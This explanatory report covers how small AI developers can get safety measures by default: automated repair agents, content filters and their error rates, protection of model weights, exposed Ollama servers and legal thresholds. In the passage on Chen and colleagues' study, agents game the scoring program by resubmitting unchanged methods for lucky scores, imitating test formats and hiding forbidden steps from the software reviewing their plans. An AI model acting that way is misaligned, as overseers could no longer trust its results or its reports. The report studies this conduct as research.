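The same work by Chen, Wen and Kirchner is the strongest reply to the judgement view, because it automates the repairs that most testing tools leave to the developer. The researchers had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers chose ten faults that existing tests could measure, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and making claims a source does not support.

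Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model, and trained it for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings. They could not copy a stronger model's answers, and the program rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

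For all ten faults, the agents' best method beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The repairs also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose their own methods, which covered seven of the faults. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results.

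An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the graphics processors. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* offers the software free for others to use on their own models. This greatly reduces the skill a fine-tuner with no safety staff needs to repair a known fault.

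The agents still needed someone to define the fault and measure it. Each fault came with three to five separate tests that the researchers had carefully checked, and when the agents had only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The founders would need several good tests of eviction advice before the agents could reliably improve it. The agents could also damage abilities that nobody measured, such as explaining a tenancy agreement in plain language.

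The researchers also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by luck, just as the founders might rerun their $18 test until it passed. Others imitated the format of the tests or hid forbidden steps from the software that reviewed their plans. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported as their best came from cheating, but they warn that an agent that pursued a high score more aggressively might be harder to catch.

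AI models have done worse at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected experienced researchers' opinions of safety research proposals and made 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly preferred. Most models did little better than chance at picking the preferred proposal. The best, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

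The gap is less certain than it looks. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the model could give a considered opinion, because the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model had no web search. The 77% figure also overstates how reliable expert judgement was, since agreement was 53% before Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only their confident opinions.

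A second study also found that AI agents were better at producing ideas than choosing between them. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six leading models propose and rank small experiments that followed up on seven papers about language technology. Other AI models judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. The agents' first choices matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the first experiment each agent wrote down.

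Choosing tests for a housing chatbot is probably easier than choosing research projects. An agent could read the company's product description and official guidance on evictions, suggest which risks are most serious and draft questions for each. Both judgement studies also set a higher standard than the letting company needs. An agent that can't match an experienced safety researcher may still choose better tests than two founders who have never designed one.

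## Can content filters be switched on for everyone?

Content filters are easier than evaluations to supply automatically, because a hosting company can run a filter on every conversation without the developer doing anything. Microsoft does this by default, and Google did until September 2024. But somebody still has to decide what to do with flagged messages, most of which are harmless when real abuse is rare.

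### Fixed categories and written policies

The traditional filter is a classifier trained on fixed categories. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and the classifier learns to tell them apart. As OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the classifier is trained only on these examples, not on the rules behind them, so a developer who wants to change a rule has to retrain it.

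The classifier scores each message in each category, such as hate or self-harm, and the product blocks or flags any message that scores above a threshold. The score often measures how likely a message is to be harmful rather than how serious the harm would be. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the filters in its Gemini API (the service through which developers use Google's models), compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might score higher, although the second is more violent.

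A newer kind of filter is a language model that reads a written policy. In October 2025 OpenAI released two free ones, called gpt-oss-safeguard. The developer supplies a policy and a message, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy. A video game forum, for example, could use it to find posts about cheating, which a general classifier would not treat as harmful. Some experts feared that these filters would give companies false assurance.

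Somebody has to write that policy, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends including instructions, definitions, a description of what does and does not break the rule, and four to six short examples. The best length seems to be 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly a page. Adding more policies makes the verdicts slightly less accurate. The letting company's two founders could probably write a page about illegal evictions in an afternoon, but they would first have to decide how to treat a tenant who asks how landlords force people out.

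The model would also be bad at judging whether advice about evictions is correct. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, the larger version answered 14% correctly and 82% wrongly without access to the web. The founders could put the legal notice periods in the policy, so that the model only had to compare an answer with that text. They would then have to update the policy whenever the law changed.

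### The accuracy and speed of gpt-oss-safeguard

In the hardest test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models received several policies at once. A model got credit for a text only if its verdict was right under every policy. The larger model met this standard for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, the version OpenAI uses internally.

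These figures are better than they sound. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, but suppose there were five and the model judged each correctly 86% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all five right only about 47% of the time.

OpenAI also tested the filters on two public sets of labelled messages and reported F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful messages that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Both sizes of the filter scored 82.9% on a set that OpenAI released in 2022. On ToxicChat, which contains people's messages to an open-source chatbot, the larger scored 79.3% and the smaller 79.9%. The general-purpose model that OpenAI turned into the larger filter scored only about 2.5 percentage points lower on each set. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than either filter.

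A small developer can at least run the smaller model, which TechInformed reports fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. It has 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion at a time, while the larger model has 117 billion in total. OpenAI warns that both can be slow and need a lot of computing, but doesn't give the delay in seconds. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, checks by its internal version of the models have used up to 16% of all the computing.

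OpenAI therefore recommends running a small, fast classifier first and passing only the messages it flags to the slower model. The classifier should miss as few harmful messages as possible, even if it flags many harmless ones. OpenAI also sometimes shows users an answer before the slow check has finished and intervenes afterwards if necessary. This removes the wait, but a user may read something harmful before OpenAI intervenes.

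### Ten harmful messages in 10,000

Suppose tenants send the letting company's chatbot 10,000 messages, and 10 of them are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | About 200 | About 9,790 | 9,990 |

Only about one flag in 22 is correct, even though the filter is good. The same filter would have an F1 score of 96% on a published test in which half the messages were harmful, but only 9% on the company's own traffic. On an abusive forum where 1,000 of the 10,000 messages were harmful, 84% of its flags would be correct.

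The founders could block every flagged message automatically, but then about 200 harmless messages would go unanswered. Some would probably come from tenants describing a landlord's threats, because those messages contain the sort of language that filters flag. Tenants whose questions were blocked would need a way to appeal, and one of the founders would have to answer their appeals.

They could instead read the flagged messages before deciding. At 200 conversations a day with five messages each, the 10,000 messages would arrive over ten days and produce about 21 flags a day. At a minute per flag and $60 an hour, reading them all would cost about $209. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives Amazon's price for the filter as $0.15 per 1,000 units of text, or $1.50 for the whole batch if each message is one unit. Making the filter free would save the founders less than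 1% of the combined cost of filtering and reading.

A second filter could reduce how much the founders have to read. Suppose they send the 209 flagged messages to gpt-oss-safeguard, and it correctly labels 90% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones. It would examine only about 2% of all messages and leave the founders 29 to read, about nine of them harmful. They would miss roughly one more harmful message but save nearly three hours. They would save less time if the second filter tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

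An open-source project has already divided the work between software and people. InstructLab, from IBM and Red Hat, lets volunteers submit questions and answers for training language models. *OneShield* (2025), a paper by the developers of the project's filter, describes how a bot automatically checked every submission, marked possible violations, and held back flagged submissions until someone on the project's team had reviewed them.

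Filters also need tuning after they are switched on. OpenAI's free moderation service scores text and images in fixed categories. OpenAI keeps upgrading the model behind it, and warns that developers who rely on particular scores may have to recalibrate. Amazon updates its filters automatically too, but AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* recommends that customers keep testing them. Unlike the automatic renewal of a website's certificate, which visitors don't notice, an automatic filter update can change which messages get through.

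### Three ways to supply a filter

How much work a filter creates also depends on how a developer gets it. A host can build the filter into the model it rents out, a company can offer it as a free service, or the developer can download and run it.

| | Built into a hosted model | Free service | Free model to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Microsoft's default filter | OpenAI's moderation service | gpt-oss-safeguard |
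| First steps for the developer | None | Request the scores and write code to act on them | Install the model, write a policy and write code to act on the verdicts |
| Who supplies the computing | The host, which may charge for it | OpenAI, up to a usage limit | The developer |
| Who receives the messages | The host, which receives them anyway | OpenAI | Only the developer |
| Who sets the rules | The host, with some choices for the developer | OpenAI sets the categories and the developer decides what to block | The developer |

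A built-in filter is the option most like Squarespace's encryption of its customers' websites. The letting company can't currently use one because it runs an open model on its own server. The free service would suit the company if its founders were willing to send tenants' messages to OpenAI. The r/LocalLLaMA member who had to keep therapy patients' data on local machines could only use a filter that also ran on those machines.

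Free libraries can reduce the work of running a filter. Mozilla.ai's documentation for *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a wrapper that sends the policy to the model and turns the reply into a simple verdict. This is the kind of standard connection participants in the Columbia Convening wanted, but the developer still has to supply the policy.

### What the big providers switch on

Four large providers have made quite different choices about what developers get if they do nothing.

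| Provider | Adjustable filters at the start | What the developer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | On for prompts and answers | Can adjust the filters, but generally needs approval to turn them off |
| Google's Gemini API | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models | Can turn on a filter for each category |
| Amazon Bedrock | None until the customer creates one | Can then apply it to every request |
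| OpenAI | No moderation scores unless the developer requests them | Can request scores and decide what to block |

Microsoft blocks hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm at medium severity or above, and also looks for attempts to get around the model's safeguards. It has trained and tested the main filters in eight languages but still advises customers to do their own testing. On models Azure sells directly, Microsoft lets only approved customers turn the filters off. The rule was even stricter in late 2025, when only "managed customers" could apply for full control and Microsoft was not accepting new ones. But for some models that other companies supply through Azure, Microsoft provides a switch that turns filtering off.

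Customers may struggle to adjust even a ready-made filter. Microsoft's guide describes the setting that flags content of low severity and above as "least restrictive", but it is the strictest, so a developer who followed that label would get far more blocked messages than expected. Developers can also lose a filter by accident. If they give an AI agent its own set of filters, that set completely replaces the one on the underlying model, so any filter they forgot to copy no longer applies.

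Google used to turn its adjustable filters on by default but now leaves them off. In July 2024, they blocked anything with a medium or high probability of harm unless the developer chose otherwise. In September 2024, Google's *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* announced that the newest models would come with these filters off so that developers could choose what suited them. The developer Simon Willison called it "a welcome change". Google now gives a different reason, "the model's inherent safety", meaning that the model's own training should make it refuse harmful requests.

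Google's current reason is plausible, since a model that reliably refuses harmful requests leaves less for a filter to catch. However, Google does not seem to have published a comparison of how much harmful content got through before and after the change. Because people tend to keep defaults, the change probably left many products without these filters, including some whose developers never considered whether to use them. Google kept a second layer of protection that nobody can turn off. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms this layer covers.

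Amazon gives customers more control over enforcing filters than over the default settings. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* announced that an organisation can impose one filter on all its accounts and that individual accounts cannot change it. This helps a company with a security team, but a two-person firm first has to learn that such filters are available and create one.

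OpenAI's arrangement also depends on the developer. A developer can request moderation scores along with each answer, but the model still answers normally, and the developer's code has to check the scores before showing the answer. OpenAI advises against blocking answers automatically based on a score, because even a sensible refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses something harmful. Developers get some protection without asking, since OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests and runs its own checks on subjects such as biology in systems including GPT-5.

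### Safety, usefulness and delay

A default filter that annoys users will not last long, so its mistakes and delays matter as much as what it catches. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared commercial filters, open classifiers and general language models instructed to act as filters. All five researchers work at Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the filters they tested.

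The table gives some of their F1 scores. PHTest contains harmless prompts that look harmful, so a low score on it means too many false alarms. SAGE contains harmful requests, so a low score means too many got through.

| Filter | Harmless prompts (PHTest) | Harmful requests (SAGE) | Average delay on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 100% | 1% | 0.07 seconds |
| Amazon Bedrock | 94% | 92% | 0.20 seconds |
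| OpenAI's moderation service | 90% | 84% | 0.28 seconds |
| Enkrypt AI | 92% | 90% | 0.05 seconds |
| GPT-4o with detailed instructions | 96% | 97% | 1.5 seconds |
| GPT-4o reasoning step by step | 96% | 96% | 4.8 seconds |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoning step by step | 86% | 99% | 8.6 seconds |

Azure's filter let through nearly all the harmful requests in the study and blocked none of the harmless ones. Its main categories don't include fraud or hacking, which may explain part of the result, and the study may not have used Microsoft's default settings. Still, a filter that blocks almost nothing is easy to leave on for everyone, so high take-up would be weak evidence that it prevents much harm.

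Amazon's filter did well on these two sets but scored only 11% on Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, a popular collection of harmless instructions. The filter evidently flagged most of these instructions, many of which ask a chatbot to play a role, as attackers also do. A developer of role-playing games would need different settings from a bank.

Slower filters were not always better. Making GPT-4o reason step by step more than tripled its delay, yet its scores fell slightly on four of the five sets of attacks. In the results from Kumar and colleagues, some filters were better than others on safety, usefulness and speed, although the researchers conclude that every gain in safety reduces usefulness or speed. Enkrypt AI's filter beat OpenAI's moderation service in every column of the table. That result needs independent confirmation, because the company's researchers helped create SAGE, one of the five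 sets of attacks, and assembled two others themselves. The language models tested are also now old, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate.

Delay causes a particular problem for chatbots that display an answer word by word. OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only when the answer is complete. The letting company would have to either make every tenant wait for the full answer or let some read text it had not yet checked.

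Occasional absurd mistakes can also turn developers against a filter. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, a developer complains that Azure blocked an application's question about whether users preferred formal or informal address, labeling it sexual content of medium severity. This is one person's complaint, but such a mistake would be hard to explain to a customer.

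### ROOST's tools and who uses them

ROOST offers free tools for safety work that content filters don't do. It started with $27 million, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. One of its tools, Osprey, applies a platform's rules to what users do and helps staff investigate abuse. The chat company Discord donated it. Another tool, Coop, sends flagged content to a person for review, records the decision and can report child abuse material to the American clearing house for such reports.

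Most evidence about who uses these tools comes from ROOST itself. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* names one adopter, Kyodo, a messaging platform whose users have sent more than 150 million messages. Kyodo's chief executive says Coop has transformed how the company protects people, especially children. ROOST also reports that an unnamed adopter with tens of millions of users estimates it has cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%.

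This 95% saving is one customer's estimate, and ROOST does not explain how the customer calculated it. It covers tools but apparently not reviewers' wages. A company of that size may well have been paying a lot for commercial software, but the letting company pays nothing now, so it would save nothing. Coop could still help the letting company's founders by keeping their decisions in one place, but they would have to run it on their own server and read the flagged messages themselves.

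*ROOST in Review* (François, 2025) reports that small and medium-sized safety teams often said they were overloaded, and that some of the most urgently needed open-source tools, especially for child safety, were still unavailable at the end of 2025. Coop's first full release has since filled part of that gap.

Download counts for a filter such as gpt-oss-safeguard would not show how many products use it. One developer's server might download the file every time it restarts, while a hosting company might download it once and filter messages for thousands of customers. Other people download a filter only to study or test it.

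Nobody seems to have counted the open-source applications that use content filters. The closest study, *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), analyzed 10,008 GitHub repositories and found 6,145 configuration files for AI agents. Those files guide coding assistants and don't show whether the finished product filters its users' messages. Researchers could use a similar method to look for code that calls a known filter, but they would also need figures from hosts, because the search would miss filters that hosts apply.

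Google probably has the most useful figures already. It knows how many developers used the adjustable filters before September 2024, and it can count how many turned them back on for the newer models. If hardly any did, most of the earlier use was due to the old default. Google could also compare complaints and harmful answers in products with and without the filters, although developers who turned them on may have riskier products.

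### Which harms a default filter can still reduce

Anyone who runs an open model themselves can remove any filter that comes with it. A default filter therefore does little to stop a determined criminal with a suitable computer, but it can still reduce harm in products that somebody else runs, such as the letting company's chatbot.

In such products, a filter is most useful against harm that nobody planned. A tenant desperate about losing their home might mention suicide, and a filter could block a harmful answer and show a helpline instead. It could also stop the chatbot from repeating a user's racist abuse. Casual misuse should fall too, because many people who would type a harmful request into a convenient chatbot would not bother to set up their own model. Nobody seems to have measured how many people give up when a filter stops them and how many go elsewhere.

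The company's most likely failure is still wrong advice about an eviction, which none of the four providers' standard categories covers. A filter for hate or violence would not flag a calm, polite answer that gives the wrong notice period.

The case for applying the same filter to everyone is strongest for content that no legitimate product needs, such as sexual images of children. Google's always-on layer covers child exploitation, which fits this reasoning. It also covers cyberattacks, but that filter is harder to apply to everyone because security teams sometimes need the same help as attackers. Games, news archives and children's tutors need different thresholds for harassment and violent content.

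## Can small developers' weights be protected by default?

Weight protection works better as an automatic default than evaluations or content filters do, because it depends less on what the model is for. A storage company can provide much of this protection before the developer has thought about security. But these defaults protect only files kept on the company's servers, and many small developers run models on their own machines.

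### Who has something to protect

A model maker with private weights has the most to lose from theft. A thief can run the model and can also extract training data from it. If the letting company's founders had trained their chatbot on real conversations with tenants, a stolen copy might repeat parts of those conversations.

A fine-tuner who publishes weights still has to stop anyone from replacing the file with an altered one. A developer who builds an application on a hosted model has only an access key to protect, but a thief could use it to run up a large bill.

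Anyone who runs a model server also needs protection, even if the model is public. A stranger who can reach the server can use the owner's computing power and perhaps read any documents connected to the model.

### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5. Each level should usually stop a stronger class of attacker than the level below it. RAND wrote the report for the largest AI companies. The table separates what a host can supply from what the developer must add, which the report does not do.

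| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What a host can supply | What the developer still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Guarded data centres, private storage, encryption, two-factor login, basic logs | Sensible permissions, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Management of encryption keys, logs of all access to the weights | Outside security reviews, qualified staff always available |
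| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Some of the restricted storage | A programme against insider threats, an elite outside team to test the defences |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | Some of the specialised hardware | Four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No complete solution | Eight independent layers, and probably government help |

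Small firms can meet most of SL1 by using a good host. RAND advises organisations at this level to rely on existing products, because home-made security is more likely to add weaknesses than remove them. It also warns that SL1 reliably stops only the most trivial attackers.

Most small firms cannot meet even SL2. A host can provide many of the technical measures, but not the staff. Keeping one person on duty at all hours would cost about $526,000 a year at $60 an hour. Having someone on call would cost less, but the letting company's two founders would have to take turns indefinitely.

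No small firm can buy protection from a determined state. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is meant to specify what SL5 requires, was only at its first revision in 2026. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3.

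Protecting weights hardly matters for most small developers. A foreign intelligence service has little reason to steal a housing chatbot when it can download the open model the chatbot is built on. The exception is a small firm that trains something dangerous, such as a specialised biology model. A hosting provider's default protections would not be enough for that firm, and somebody would have to recognise the danger before deciding how to store the weights.

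### Which default stops which mistake

Small developers are more likely to lose weights through an ordinary mistake than through an elaborate attack. The table lists four common problems and the default that helps most with each.

| What goes wrong | Default that helps | What it leaves open | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| An access key leaks, for example in published code | Keys that expire within hours | A thief can act before the key expires | Usually free from large hosts, but takes time to set up |
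| Someone makes a storage folder public | Private storage with a block on public access | The owner can remove the block | No extra charge at Amazon |
| A careless insider shares a login or copies the weights | Two-factor login, limited permissions and logs | Authorised people can still make copies | Login and permissions are usually free; detailed logs may cost extra |
| Someone alters the file | A digital signature that software checks before loading the model | No protection if the user's software skips the check | Free signing tools exist |

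Encryption is missing from the table because it stops none of these mistakes on its own. It protects the weights if someone steals a disk or finds a discarded one, but the host automatically decrypts the file for anyone with valid credentials, including a thief with a leaked access key. A developer who sees the word "encrypted" beside a file could easily think it is safer than it is, as shoppers did with the padlock.

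Two-factor login has a similar gap. It protects people's accounts, but a program that fetches weights overnight cannot type a code from a phone, so it uses an access key. If that key never expires, a copy that leaks in March will still work in December unless someone notices the leak and cancels the key. Keys for Ollama's cloud service, for example, do not expire. Short-lived keys need to be replaced automatically, as 90-day certificates do.

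A signature makes it possible to detect altered weights, which a safetensors file can still contain. But, as with DNSSEC, one party has to sign and another has to check the signature. A platform could do both by signing each upload and building the check into its download software.

These defaults don't protect copies that leave the host. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate route to theft. If one of the letting company's founders downloads the model to a laptop for testing, the weights are only as safe as the laptop. Storage settings can't protect a firm's know-how either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that valuable techniques are spread across code, messages and people's memories, and that some can leak in a brief conversation.

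### How Amazon blocked public folders

The closest precedent for protecting weights by default comes from cloud storage. Amazon's S3 service keeps customers' files in containers called buckets. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, buckets have always been private by default, so they were public only if a customer, or a customer's software, had made them so. Some customers had good reasons, such as publishing images for a website, but the private default didn't stop others from exposing files by mistake.

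In 2018 Amazon added Block Public Access, a second safeguard that overrides attempts to make a storage bucket public. It was on by default for buckets that customers created in Amazon's web console, but not for those they created with scripts and other software. That left many technical users without the default protection, because they often create buckets this way.

Amazon closed this gap more than four years later. On 13 December 2022, AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) announced that the block would apply to every new bucket, however the customer created it. AWS (2023) reports that the rollout began on 5 April 2023 and had reached all regions by 28 April. Amazon said it made the change to apply its long-standing advice automatically.

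Customers can still create a public bucket, but they have to remove the block before granting public access. A script that tries to grant access without removing the block gets an error. Amazon believed that most applications did not need public buckets, so the new default would inconvenience relatively few customers, and it gave them nearly four months' notice.

Nobody seems to have published a count that shows whether exposures fell. Amazon could produce one, because its two-stage rollout created a natural comparison. Buckets created in the web console already had the block by default before April 2023, when it also became the default for new buckets created with other software. If the default worked, mistaken exposures should have become rarer among new buckets in the second group and changed little in the first. Outside researchers can find public buckets, but they can't easily count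 private ones or tell how a customer created a bucket.

The change did not affect existing buckets, so one that a customer opened by mistake in 2016 could still be open. Hugging Face's switch to safer files likewise did not cover old models. But a model maker who creates a bucket today has the protection before uploading anything.

### Is Ollama private by default?

Many small developers run models with Ollama, free software that downloads a model and lets other programs send it prompts. According to Ollama's documentation, an ordinary installation accepts connections only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to connect to itself. Other machines can't reach the model, so the lack of a login requirement matters little.

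This arrangement becomes inconvenient when the model and its user are on different machines. Digital Citizen's *How to Expose Ollama to the Network on Windows* gives the examples of a second PC, a phone and a web interface running elsewhere. Changing the setting takes less than two minutes. The letting company might need to change it too, if its website ran on one server and its model on another with a graphics card.

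Some guides include this change in the normal set-up. *How to set up a provider*, from the documentation for the website software Drupal, shows how to open Ollama's port (the numbered channel it uses for network traffic) in the firewall and make Ollama accept connections on every address. These steps make the model reachable but don't add a login.

Sources disagree about whether Ollama's defaults are to blame for exposed servers. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* lists default configurations among the causes of exposure for self-hosted models and criticises Ollama's defaults and documentation for not emphasising security. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, describes Ollama as private by design until someone changes one setting.

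SentinelLABS, a security research group, is right about the ordinary installation. But Ollama also comes as a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. People usually start the container with software called Docker, and the command in Ollama's documentation opens the port without restricting who can connect. Docker warns that opening ports this way is "insecure by default" because it makes them available to the outside world as well as to the computer running the container.

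Someone who copies that command onto a rented server may therefore put an unprotected model on the internet without knowingly changing any default. A home router usually blocks outside connections unless the owner has set it to allow them. The container is also very popular. Unraid, which makes software for home servers, lists about 189 million downloads of it, though this probably includes many repeat downloads by the same users.

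Owners may also believe that they have closed the port when they haven't. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide to securing these servers, explains that Docker sends traffic past ufw, a common Linux firewall, so blocking the port in ufw has no effect. Docker tightened its defaults in version 28, but according to its announcement, the change covers only ports that the user has not deliberately opened, so it does not protect the port that Ollama's command opens.

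Ollama's local software still had no login as of late November 2026, according to its documentation, although its cloud service requires one. The documentation also shows how to make a model reachable from other machines through a proxy or tunnel. None of those examples includes a login, so the owner has to know that one is missing and add it.

### Why the counts of open servers differ

SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, recorded 175,108 Ollama servers that were open to the internet at some point during 293 days. Most did not stay open for long. The researchers saw 36% of the servers only once, while about 23,000 that appeared consistently accounted for roughly three quarters of all sightings.

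The total is so high partly because it is cumulative. The address of a home internet connection can also change, so the same computer may be counted several times. Suppose the 23,000 core servers stayed open throughout and the other 152,000 were each open for an average of two weeks. On a typical day, about 7,300 of those 152,000 would have been open (152,000 × 14 / 293), and a scan would have found roughly 30,000 servers, including the core ones.

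*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a researcher's blog post, gives a figure of about 25,000, close to that estimate. Other counts are much lower.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | Ollama servers seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | Exposed Ollama servers | About 25,000 |
| Cornelißen, reporting a scan by the security company Rapid7 | Open Ollama servers found on 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |
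| Cisco | Open Ollama servers found through an existing index in 2025 | 1,139, of which 214 answered with a working model |

Cisco's researchers searched Shodan, an index of connected devices, rather than scanning the internet themselves. They acknowledge that they would have missed servers that Shodan had not recorded, that used an unusual port or that did not identify themselves as Ollama. Counts also depend on how much proof researchers require. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) argues that they should confirm that both the software and a model are present, not just that a port is open.

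Rapid7 and SentinelLABS used different methods, so the problem hasn't necessarily shrunk even though Rapid7's figure is only a third of SentinelLABS's steady core. Counts of AI systems in general suggest that it has grown. *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys found a 63% increase in exposed AI infrastructure of all kinds in nine months. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI access points, only 2% of them behind a web login.

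### What the open servers expose

Most open servers probably contain no secret weights. SentinelLABS found the same three model families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, at the top of every ranking, and anyone can legally download those. But Cisco found rarer models that seemed to be self-trained or customised, some with names that identified their owners. Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network* warns that an outsider can take the models from an exposed server. One open port can therefore expose a small firm's private model, even if its storage company protects the stored weights.

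Owners of public models can still lose money and privacy. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 54.8% of the open servers in its scan. On 79%, at least one listed model ran in Ollama's cloud. If the server is signed in, strangers may be able to use that model at the owner's expense, but Rapid7 did not test how many servers were signed in. SentinelLABS found that nearly half of the servers it recorded could call other software, which might give access to a company's files or internal systems.

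Some of the harm from an open server falls on people other than its owner. A spammer can use the server to write messages while the owner pays for the electricity, and the owner may never notice. Varian described the same problem with hijacked home computers.

### A private default needs a safe way to share

Amazon's storage buckets and ordinary Ollama installations both start out private, and the owner can change that. Amazon's default is easier to keep because few customers need a public bucket. Those who want to share files with particular colleagues can grant them access while public access stays blocked. Ollama has no built-in equivalent, so an owner who wants to use a model from a phone has to either open it to every device that can reach the port or set up another tool.

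A safe default can fail when ordinary use requires people to change it and nothing safe takes its place, as happened with Ollama. Research on pensions and organ donation would not reveal this problem, because a worker who stays in a pension plan can carry on as before. People who keep Ollama's default can't do what they set out to do, so they will change it however strongly people tend to accept defaults. The easiest guide to follow may not tell them to add a login.

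Safe alternatives exist, but they take extra work. *Remote Ollama access via Tailscale or WireGuard, no public ports*, a guide on a personal website, recommends linking the owner's devices through a private network so that the model never appears on the public internet. WireGuard is free, but the owner has to install it on each device, which is much more trouble than changing one setting.

A simpler option would be for Ollama to create a random key whenever an owner allows outside connections, and to refuse requests without it. The owner would copy the key once into the phone or website that needed access. Existing programs that connect without a key would stop working until somebody updated them, so Ollama would need to warn users first, as PyTorch did before it restricted pickle files.

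Hosting companies could close the port in the ready-made set-ups they offer for running models, and include a login for customers who need remote access. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* argues that Hetzner, Contabo, OVH and others promote these set-ups without properly explaining the risk. Safer set-ups would not reach everyone, because SentinelLABS attributed 32% of open servers to the largest cloud companies and another 32% to home and telecom networks, where there is often no hosting company to choose safer settings.

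The quickest fix would be to add ten characters, "127.0.0.1:", to the port setting in Ollama's container command, so that only programs on the same computer could connect. How much this would help depends on why the servers are open, which the scans don't show. If most owners copied the command without intending remote access, far fewer new servers should be open to the internet after the change. If most wanted remote access, they would delete the ten characters, and the number of open servers would barely fall until Ollama added a login.

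## Who would require safety measures of small developers, and who would pay

Small AI developers face almost no outside pressure to adopt safety measures of the kind Chrome put on websites to adopt encryption when it warned users about unencrypted ones. Most AI safety law applies only to the largest companies, and the platforms and customers that small developers depend on rarely demand tests or filters. The main exception is a European ban on AI systems that make fake nude images of real people or sexual images of children. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026) and has no exemption for small firms.

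### How much training brings a developer under the law

Under several laws, whether a developer is regulated depends on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its maker must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

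American thresholds are higher. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same figures. Under the federal framework of June 2026, companies can give the government early access to new models, but the framework covers only the most capable ones.

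These thresholds are easier to compare as computing costs. If a rented graphics processor performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, 10^25 about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. A small company with investors could therefore cross the lowest European threshold, but is very unlikely to cross the others. The broadcaster that builds Māori speech models almost certainly falls below all of them.

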